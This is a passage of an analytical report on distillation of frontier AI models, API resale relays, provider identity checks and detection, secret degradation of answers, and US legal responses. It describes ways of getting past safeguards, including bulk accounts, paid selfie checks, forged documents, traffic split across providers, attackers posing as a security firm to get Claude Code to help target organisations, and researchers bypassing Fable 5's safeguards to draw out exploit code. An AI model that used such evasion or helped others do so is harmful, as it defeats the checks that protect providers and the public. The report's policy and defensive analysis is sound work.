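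On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

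OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made it possible, but it hasn't said what the protections are. If OpenAI's real concern was that SpaceX might ignore a contract, stricter wording alone would not help much. An outside audit might help, as might technical limits that prevent the editor's maker from storing OpenAI's answers or xAI's researchers from reaching the stored copies. Without knowing whether the agreement includes such measures, outsiders can't tell how much safer OpenAI's outputs are than they were in August.

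There may also have been commercial reasons. TechCrunch guessed, and Clubic repeated, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX didn't want to weaken a product it had just bought for $60 billion. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

There is no public evidence in any of the three cases that a licensed coding tool passed a provider's answers to a rival for training. This is weak reassurance, because any such evidence would be in the companies' own storage and training records, which no outsider has examined.

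### When a toolmaker trains its own model

Cursor was helping SpaceX train a model before SpaceX owned the company. In June 2026, SpaceX said that its AI division had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months and would soon release the model in Cursor and Grok Build, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX's statement did not describe the training data.

A change-of-control clause can take effect too late to stop a company from sharing data with its future owner. OpenAI's right to cancel began when SpaceX took over Cursor in August, but SpaceX and Cursor had been working together since at least the spring. If Cursor contributed its users' records to the joint model, it could have done so months before OpenAI could act on the takeover. There is no evidence that it did, and it could have contributed engineers, software or test problems instead.

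Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reports that xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, told staff in May to deal with Cursor employees only as far as the technical partnership required. This is a common precaution before a merger, because competition law generally requires the companies to operate separately until the deal closes. The instruction doesn't show that xAI was worried about OpenAI's outputs, and it presumably allowed joint training as part of the partnership.

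To show that it had followed a provider's terms, a toolmaker that disclosed training on customer data would also have to say whether the data included answers from other companies' models, how it had removed them, and whether it had used people's reactions to those answers. Its customers would want to know whether their private code was included and whether they had agreed to that.

### Security or competition

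Providers compete with many of the toolmakers they supply. Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, four months before it cut off Windsurf. OpenAI sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. A provider that restricts a toolmaker's access may both reduce the risk of copying and gain customers for its own product. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's decision turned access to models into a "competitive instrument".

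Toolmakers have few ways to protect themselves. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Cursor had alternatives, and Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. A toolmaker that depended on one provider for most of its traffic could lose its business before it could rebuild its product around another model, especially with less than a week's notice.

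Providers reply that they don't owe competitors their best models. Kaplan made this argument about Windsurf, and it is reasonable for a company short of computing power. But it concerns competition, so it doesn't support a claim that the cutoff was needed for security. OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux instead said the decision about Cursor came down to trust, and Musk's testimony gave OpenAI a specific reason not to trust Cursor's new owner.

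Both motives were probably present in the Cursor case. The security concern would be more convincing if OpenAI had described the protections it wanted before announcing the cutoff, since Cursor could then have accepted or refused them. The December agreement suggests that acceptable protections existed, but they may have taken three months to build, as OpenAI's mention of technical progress implies.

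A provider could make its decisions easier to judge by publishing one rule for all toolmakers owned by model developers. The rule could require a toolmaker to keep the provider's answers out of training data, let an independent auditor check this, and delete old records after a takeover. If the provider then cut off a company that had met these conditions, it could not easily call that a security measure. Toolmakers would at least know what they had to do to keep their access.

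Rival AI companies still do business with each other when it benefits them. Anthropic, which cut off xAI's programmers in January, now rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports payments of $1.25 billion a month.

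## Identity checks, ownership rules and detection, and how well they have worked

A contract protects a provider only if the customer has told the truth about who they are, so providers check the identity of people and companies when they open accounts, and then monitor what the accounts do. An identity check can stop someone before they send any requests, but it can't show what they will do with the answers. Monitoring can catch a customer who passed the identity check and is distilling the model, but only after the provider has answered some of their requests.

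### What each check establishes

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Country list, enforced by network address | Where the connection appears to start | Where the user is |
| Phone number | Someone received a code at that number | Who it was |
| Payment card and billing address | The card works and the address matches | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Organisation verification | A person with a valid ID vouches for the organisation | Who owns it and who uses its account |
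| Ownership rule | Which companies may not buy | Whether the declared owners are the real ones |
| Photo ID and selfie | A person matching the document took part | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Vetted access | Someone has examined a named organisation and its purpose | What its staff later do with the answers |

Phone and card checks mainly make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. A relay with thousands of accounts needs a steady supply of phone numbers and cards, while one person needs only one of each.

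OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025 and requires it for some of its more advanced models. Someone from the organisation presents a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit probably matters more than the document check, because a relay operator would need IDs from 1,000 people to verify 1,000 organisations at once.

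As Qian describes it, Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 bars any entity that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company loses access even if all its staff live in Singapore. A firm with 40% Chinese ownership passes this test, whatever it plans to do with the model's answers. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer, which shell companies are used to hide.

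Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, when they use Claude in certain ways or their account shows signs of trouble. This spares most customers from handing over their documents, but an account that looks ordinary may never be checked. Qian's own use of Claude from mainland China did not trigger the check. She also says that forged documents and deepfakes can defeat remote checks, and brokers pay real people to complete them. A provider could ask for a new selfie every few weeks, which would force an account seller to find the same person again but would also annoy honest customers.

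Special programmes need closer checks than ordinary accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Such programmes presumably offer cheaper or wider access, which gives people a reason to pretend to qualify.

Anthropic chooses which customers can use its most sensitive model, Claude Mythos 5. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Vetting helps here because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state posed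 as a security company carrying out authorised tests, and so got Claude Code to help them target about 30 organisations. A provider that has already verified that a customer is a real security company doesn't have to guess from the prompt, but it can vet only a limited number of customers this closely.

On a cloud platform, the cloud company has the contract, so it has to do most of the checking. Anthropic says relay networks spread their accounts over its own API and other companies' clouds, so strict checks on one route may just push people to another. One reseller pooled AWS's free credits for new customers, which suggests that signing up there in bulk was not very hard. Anthropic can't read prompts on Amazon Bedrock, so it can't use them to catch a customer AWS has missed.

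### Knowing the customer's customers

These checks apply to the account holder, so once a relay's account passes, everyone who uses it gets access without being checked. The same is true of a university or a licensed aggregator, though these can normally identify their users. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same route as a blocked programmer.

Under a duty to know the customer's customer, an intermediary would have to identify people before serving them, keep the records, give each customer a fixed code, and attach it to each of their requests. The provider could then block one customer without learning their name, and ask for the name only if it opened an investigation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs already have an optional field for such a code. If one reseller bought from another, each would have to pass the codes along, and somebody would have to audit the resellers.

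Suppose 100 of an aggregator's 10 million users are distilling a model. If the provider sees only the aggregator's single account, it must either cut off everyone or tolerate the 100. If the aggregator attached a permanent code to each user's requests, the provider could block only those 100. They might come back under new names, so the aggregator would need its own identity checks. Honest users would lose some privacy, because the provider could use the codes to build up a history of each person's requests.

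A relay could invent the codes, giving one lab's requests 500 different codes or giving 500 students the same one. The duty would therefore mainly improve control over intermediaries that already obey the rules. It might still help expose a relay posing as an ordinary business, because the relay would have to invent a believable workforce and keep its behaviour consistent for months.

### The order that required a nationality check

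According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Complying required a kind of check that Anthropic couldn't perform. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

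The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order came after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case also producing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. It was not about resale or distillation. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* likewise argues that the order did little for security while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

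The usual account checks were no help in complying because they don't establish nationality. A French engineer living in Ohio may have an American phone number, bank card and network address, while an American in Paris may have none of these. Many driving licences don't show citizenship either. Anthropic would have needed its business customers to sort their staff by nationality, and each licensed wrapper to sort its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking users' nationality.

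The episode doesn't prove that nationality checks are impossible, since Anthropic could have asked everyone for a passport if it had had several months. But it would have lost many customers and still wouldn't have known who was using each account. Mythos 5 was easier to handle because it had few users. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use the model again on 26 June, four days before lifting the general controls.

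To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic kept the same rules on who could use it and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### How providers look for distillation

Distillation is harder for classifiers to detect, because each request may be acceptable by itself. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded), notes that every common method has harmless uses. A company testing its customer-service chatbot might ask Claude to grade thousands of answers and explain the marks, and a lab training a student model might send the same requests.

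One distillation method doesn't require unusual prompts. The student and teacher models answer the same questions, and a third model learns to tell their answers apart. Training then adjusts the student until the third model can't distinguish them. The teacher's provider sees only the questions, which could be about anything.

Providers therefore look for patterns over many requests. Anthropic has classifiers for prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning, and separate tools for finding accounts that act together. Qian describes how Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations, earlier found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. Spammers repeat themselves a great deal, though, and Qian expects Clio to have much more trouble with someone who splits a harmful inquiry into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over many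 accounts.

A provider can look for links between accounts. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a device with C, the provider can examine requests from all three together. But these links can be misleading, since students on one campus may share a network address and colleagues may share a company card.

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommends comparing what customers pay for with how much they use, and watching for new accounts that reach their limits immediately. Other signs in the advisory, according to Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026), are a shared account that connects from many addresses and programs, and use that continues day and night without the breaks a person would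 take.

Businesses do all of these things for ordinary reasons. A company that moves its software to another provider may reach its limit on the first day. A coding agent can work through the night. A subscriber who gets far more than $200 of use from a $200 plan may just be a busy programmer. Paganini warns that companies with many developers could trigger false alarms.

A distiller can also divide its traffic among several providers and clouds so that none of them sees much of it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which might be network addresses or recurring prompt wording, with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Axios reported that the White House promised in an April memo to share intelligence about the campaigns, including the tactics behind them. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the memo also promised to help companies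 coordinate their defences and to develop best practices with them. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but was "underwhelmed" by the specific actions.

In September the agencies again asked providers, clouds and aggregators to compare what they see. SecureWorld notes that there is no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would run one or what legal protection participants would have. Such a system would also need a way to correct mistakes, because if one provider wrongly lists a customer's address and the others act on it, the customer could lose access to every leading model at once.

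### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

If distillers are rare, most of the accounts flagged by even a very accurate test will be honest. For example, if 1,000 out of 1,000,000 accounts belong to distillers, a test that catches 99% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 990 distiller accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

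In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, *s* the share of distillers the test catches and *f* the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged accounts that are distillers = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The result depends heavily on *f*. With the same million accounts and the same 99% detection rate:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number of honest accounts flagged | Number of distillers flagged | Distillers' share of flagged accounts |
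|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 990 | 91% |

Distillers may be rarer than 1 in 1,000. For example, if 25,000 of 100 million accounts were distilling, that would be 1 in 4,000. Only about 2% of the accounts flagged by the test with a 1% error rate would then be distillers.

Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new system for blocking distillation had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The article doesn't specify whether this is a share of accounts or of requests. If it is a share of accounts, the middle row of the table applies, and up to half of the flagged accounts could be honest. If it is a share of requests, a coding agent that makes 50 requests per job would be wrongly blocked in up to 5% of its jobs, assuming the errors were random.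 The errors probably aren't random, because people whose normal work resembles distillation are likely to be blocked repeatedly.

Combining several signs can make detection much more accurate. In the first example, a flagged account is ten times as likely to be honest as to be a distiller. If the provider finds a second sign that is ten times as common among distillers, such as a card shared with a banned account, the odds become roughly even. A third sign of the same strength raises the probability that the account is a distiller to about 91%.

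Combining these signs works only if they are independent among honest customers. Automation will make an honest company send many requests, work all night and repeat its prompts. A provider that treats these as three separate pieces of evidence will become much too sure that the company is a distiller.

A test whose flags are right only 9% of the time can still be useful, depending on what the provider does next. In the example, it narrows a million accounts to about 11,000 worth examining. The provider could ask those customers for ID, or have someone look at how their accounts are linked. This would take most honest customers a few minutes. If the provider banned all 11,000 automatically, nearly 10,000 honest customers would lose their accounts.

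### Giving suspects worse answers in secret

The advisory also recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. Providers would not tell customers about the changes, which according to SecureWorld could include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a change of style.

The case for secrecy is that an operator whose account is banned knows exactly which one to replace. Relays can do this within hours. If the answers get worse instead, the operator may keep paying for them and discover the problem only after training a model. The possibility alone might discourage some labs. In his April memo for the White House, quoted by Axios, Kratsios wrote that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models as detection improves.

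The objection to degrading answers for suspicious accounts is that honest customers would pay for answers the provider had deliberately made worse. A company that uses Claude to check thousands of similar medical records, for instance, might look suspicious. Its software might then start missing things, and the company would not know why. A banned customer at least knows there is a decision to appeal. In the example with a 1% error rate, degrading every flagged account would affect ten honest customers for each distiller.

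The agencies seem to have considered this. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the altered responses are meant for "high-confidence" malicious requests, which should leave out most of these customers. But no one outside the provider could check the provider's confidence. SecureWorld adds that, now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user may wonder whether their answers are being altered.

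Researchers have particular reason to worry because many evaluations send hundreds of similar problems and ask the model to show its reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the advisory calls for telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. That protects people the provider knows, but a graduate student with an ordinary account could unknowingly publish the weakened model's score as the real model's.

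Relays make the problem worse because one account may carry requests from both a lab and dozens of programmers. If the provider weakened its answers to the lab, it would weaken them for the programmers too, and they would probably blame the relay. Anyone who tested the relay and got poor answers would find it harder to tell whether the relay had substituted a cheaper model or the provider had weakened the real one.

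Distillers may also be better than honest customers at noticing defensive countermeasures. The agencies say the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting them. A distiller can send the same questions through several accounts and compare the results, which a small business using the model has no reason to do.

Some alterations would do little harm to an honest customer, such as solving a problem in a different but correct way. They would probably not harm a student model much either, since further training undid the milder versions of antidistillation sampling. A strong secret defence is therefore hard to justify unless the provider is almost certain that the account is being used for distillation, and in that case the provider could close the account instead.

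Anthropic is more open about some of its other restrictions. For example, it tells users when Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier diverts their request to an older model. This notice gives attackers useful information, but it also lets honest programmers rephrase the request or complain.

### How well the controls have worked

Anthropic's early controls did not stop large campaigns. It introduced new classifiers and stricter verification in February 2026 and selfie checks in April, but Alibaba still carried out 151 million exchanges between May and July.

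Resale also continued. The steep discounts that Qian reported in May were available a month after the selfie checks began. If the checks had made accounts scarce, relays would probably have had to charge more. There is also no sign of a shrinking market in Team Cymru's later server counts.

The checks do impose a cost, since brokers have sold completed ones for about $10 each. At that price, verifying 20,000 accounts would cost $200,000, and replacing them all every month would cost $2.4 million a year. Alibaba could easily afford this, but a small relay that sells cheap tokens to students might not be able to, especially if Anthropic bans its accounts before they earn the money back. Identity checks and detection therefore strengthen each other, because each ban forces the relay to pay for another check.

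The best evidence of success came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times, the company measured this data in reasoning tokens and had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The article doesn't report how many of those bans were mistakes.

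The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the main changes. Anthropic now controls how Claude's reasoning moves between accounts, which presumably closes the weakness that labs had used to read encrypted reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Persistent abusers face bans and usage caps, and Anthropic charges for the queries it blocks. Users blocked by mistake could reasonably object to that charge.

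A large drop is plausible, because fixing one flaw can stop every campaign that relied on it. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers collected 100 units of data before the change, all of which Anthropic could see, and now collect 25, of which it can see 5. Anthropic would report a 95% fall when the real fall was 75%. No outsider has checked the figure, and the company has an interest in showing that its defences work.

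A 99% cut could also leave a distiller with a useful amount. If it had applied to all of Alibaba's exchanges, about 1.5 million would have remained, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Distillers can also still collect final answers, and the experiments with reconstructed traces suggest that such traces can replace some of the missing reasoning. Distillers therefore probably lose less than the fall in reasoning tokens implies.

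Anthropic says its defences also cost it significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune. At Fable 5's launch price for input, each trillion tokens would be worth $10 million. The real loss was probably lower, because relays often use free credits, flat-rate subscriptions or stolen cards. Still, giving up paying customers is stronger evidence that a provider takes the problem seriously than publishing accusations alone.

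Anthropic says that Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions kept Zhipu away from the newest model, but that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If Anthropic is right about where those capabilities came from, the controls on older models were too weak or came too late.

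Bans seem to have worn down some ordinary users in China by late 2026. Xiaopai Liu, for example, was unsure about replacing the next account he lost, although a better Gemini model was part of the reason. A small company may decide that replacing accounts is too much trouble, but a lab has more money and may not need an account at all.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that purchases of other people's conversation logs, such as the one Anthropic attributes to SenseTime, are hard to stop. The buyer never faces an identity check. If the October defences work as well as Anthropic says, they will make such logs more valuable.

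## Legal action against resellers and unauthorised distillation

When identity checks and detection fail, a provider can sue or ask a government to act. The strength of the case depends on what the reseller or distiller did. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* distinguishes crimes in the resale trade, such as card theft, from breaches of a provider's terms. For a breach alone, the provider can close the account and claim compensation, but the offender does not face prison.

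### What a provider or prosecutor would have to prove

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The provider has to show that a customer accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance and breach are easy to prove against the person who opened the account, but that person may be an Indonesian villager who was paid a dollar or two for a selfie. The relay's customers, or a lab that bought logs, may never have agreed to the provider's terms. The provider could accuse the lab of inducing the relay to break its contract, but would have to show that the lab knew about the contract and encouraged the breach.

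The loss is also hard to measure. If Alibaba's accounts paid for their tokens, Anthropic received a fee for every answer. Its real loss would be the business that a better Qwen model took from Claude, and nobody knows how much Claude's answers improved Qwen. Under American law, a provider could also face an objection if it doesn't own its model's answers. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts, partly because X was using its terms to control material whose copyright belonged to its users.

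The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Remler and Hayum (2026), in *Adversarial Distillation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, say that using fraudulent credentials may violate it. But the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not violated it because he was entitled to use the database. A distiller with a genuine account can make a similar argument.

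The act works much better against someone who uses a stolen key. Cases involving accounts in false names fall somewhere in between. A written warning would help the provider, since a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the company Power Ventures broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

Wire fraud requires a deliberate lie, sent electronically, to obtain money or property. Paying with a stolen card easily qualifies. A relay that pays the full price but lies about where its customers live might argue that the provider lost nothing. That defence weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person who gets a contract by lying can commit fraud without intending the victim to lose money. Prosecutors might still have to persuade a court that access to a model counts as property. Remler and Hayum write that payments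 for fraudulent accounts could also be money laundering.

A trade-secret claim requires that the information is valuable because others don't know it, that the provider took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone obtained it by improper means. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret because any paying customer can get them. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because providers encrypt or summarise it. American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it counts misrepresentation as improper, so the use of false accounts would strengthen the provider's claim. Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets.

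Copyright is probably the provider's weakest legal claim. American copyright requires a human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. Much of what a model writes may therefore have no copyright owner. Copyright also protects the wording of an answer but not the skill needed to produce it, which a student model can learn without repeating the wording.

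A relay's customers may have a better copyright claim than the provider does. Copyright normally protects code that a programmer wrote, so the code's owner could sue a relay that sold it or a lab that trained on it. The lab would probably argue that training is fair use, as American AI companies do when authors sue them.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against the group it calls Storm-2139 avoided most of these difficulties because it concerned stolen keys. The group ran a relay called "oai reverse proxy", which resold access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Remler and Hayum, the group used stolen credentials, and the service generated deepfake images of people without their consent.

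Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, initially against ten people it could not name. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal trademark and racketeering laws, and a copyright statute that forbids bypassing technical locks. It also made state-law claims of trespass and interference with contracts. Microsoft had to show that the keys belonged to its customers and that the defendants had used them without permission, but not that anyone had copied a model's abilities.

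The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said the seizure helped it gather evidence about the people involved, and that suspected members later emailed its lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

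The clearest results so far are the seizure and the naming of suspects, while the outcome for the four defendants is unclear. An American court can rule against someone who never appears, but Microsoft would struggle to collect damages from a person in Iran. Remler and Hayum use the case to illustrate the limits of enforcement, since relay operators can start again under a new company name.

The lawsuit is a useful model for cases of stolen credentials, where the victim can point to a particular key. It offers much less guidance on a relay that pays for its accounts, or a lab that trains on a model's answers. Seizing websites one at a time would also be slow, because Team Cymru found the trade's servers on hundreds of networks.

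### The White House memo and the Commerce rule

NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, created no new offence and set no rules for resellers. Defense One notes that the memo named no companies. The Next Web reports that, apart from promising help to American AI companies, the memo committed the government only to exploring ways to punish distillers.

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule does have legal force, but it concerns chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a seller to have a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

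National Law Review (2026) explains the threshold, which is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For each chip,

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

where a multiply-accumulate is the basic step in a neural network's arithmetic, the rate is in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold.

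The rule doesn't cover ordinary purchases of answers through an API, because it measures access to chips rather than requests or tokens. A Chinese student who uses Claude through a relay, for example, is renting far fewer than 758 chips. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A very large customer of a model running abroad might raise a harder question about what counts as "access".

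Under the rule, a chip seller has to collect information about the data centre's customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the government may presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use. This part of the rule would be useful in the resale market, where no equivalent rule makes a licensed aggregator tell Anthropic or OpenAI who its customers are.

The rule may slow Chinese labs more than any action against relays would. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects anti-distillation measures to affect the later stages of training first and limits on rented chips to affect the large initial training runs. One unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations predicts that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than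 a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. The rule may not end all such access, because some operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

The Commerce Department has directly restricted access to a model once, in its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to the provision of access as unprecedented. Ten days earlier, Remler and Hayum had written that the department did not treat answers delivered through an API as a controlled item. The order shows that the department was willing to do so for particular models, but the order applied to one company and lasted 18 days, so it doesn't settle what the general rules cover.

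### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed but the Senate has not, might settle the matter. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes it as allowing Commerce to require licences for remote access to covered equipment when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Remler and Hayum say this would include APIs that return a model's answers. On that reading, a person who sends Claude a prompt is remotely using the chips that run it, while a narrower reading would count only the company that controls the chips as using them. If the bill becomes law, Commerce will have to say which reading applies.

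Other bills deal with distillation itself. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require assessments of who is extracting capabilities, create a public list and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

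| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on access to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April | None directly; it instructs agencies |
| Commerce's remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Doesn't cover ordinary API use |
| Remote Access Security Act | House passed it; Senate has not | May allow licences for API access |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | House committee approved it in April; still pending | Would authorise sanctions for unauthorised extraction |
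| BLADE Act | Four senators introduced it in August | Would require sanctions on distillers and some resellers |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in the House on 22 October | None; it would create voluntary standards |

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes the last of these bills, which would have the government's standards institute work with companies to define distillation attacks and recommend defences. The pending bills have little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Members of both parties want to add export controls to the annual defence bill, but the campaign Kasanmascheff describes is about chips, not resellers.

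### Whom the BLADE Act would reach

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, is the clearest attempt to cover resellers in law. It defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the person also bypasses an access control, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid this use of the outputs. The government could infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

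The definition sets no minimum scale. It would cover a student in Paris who trained a small chatbot on Claude's answers in breach of such terms, although the government would be unlikely to pursue the case. Remler and Hayum exclude such cases from their own definition of adversarial distillation by requiring extraction "at scale" for a foreign adversary.

The bill also covers any "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a foreign person who knowingly provides accounts that let people in countries such as China or Russia get around an AI provider's location limits. The definition doesn't require distillation, so a small relay in Shanghai that sells Claude to students would qualify. It excludes anyone who only disguises users' locations to help them speak freely online.

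The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify distillers and resellers, and 210 days to add those who carried out or assisted extraction to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on this list. The president would also have to freeze the American property of everyone identified, including resellers not involved in distillation, unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

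Yet these penalties could miss some important intermediaries. They apply only to a "person of concern", defined as a foreign person that is in a listed country, has its headquarters or ultimate parent there, acts under the direction of someone there, or carries out extraction itself. An independent relay operator in Singapore could sell to Chinese customers and fall outside the definition. So could a reseller's shell company in the United States, because the bill treats any company formed under American law as a US person, though prosecutors could still use fraud law against the shell company's owners.

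### Sanctions, prosecution and the objections

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that the US government already has the legal tools to act against resellers. The president could use emergency economic powers without waiting for Congress, for example to freeze a reseller's assets or forbid American companies from serving it. Prosecutors could bring fraud charges or ask foreign police for help.

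Supporters of sanctions disagree about whom to target first. Remler and Hayum would begin by freezing the assets of intermediaries in documented campaigns and barring American companies from serving the labs, then freeze the labs' assets if they continued. The Just Security proposal would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then target relay operators and individual researchers. Starting with the labs does less harm to students and programmers, and it makes more sense if the aim is to stop distillation, since a new relay can open within hours but a lab can't easily replace its chips, staff and reputation.

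The Entity List has a poor record here, though. Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025 over its role in China's military modernisation, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still distilling Claude in mid-2026. The listing wasn't designed to stop that, and other listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks. The Atlantic Council, drawing partly on research into the spyware market, similarly criticises restrictions on named companies because they stay fixed while corporate structures change. It recommends rules for the whole market, including resellers and subsidiaries.

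The main obstacle to prosecution is jurisdiction. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment might limit a suspect's travel without bringing them to court. Sanctions don't require an arrest, but a relay that takes payment through WeChat and hides from American companies has few American assets to freeze. Sanctions would hurt more if the relay relied on foreign banks or on stablecoins, whose issuers can block individual wallets.

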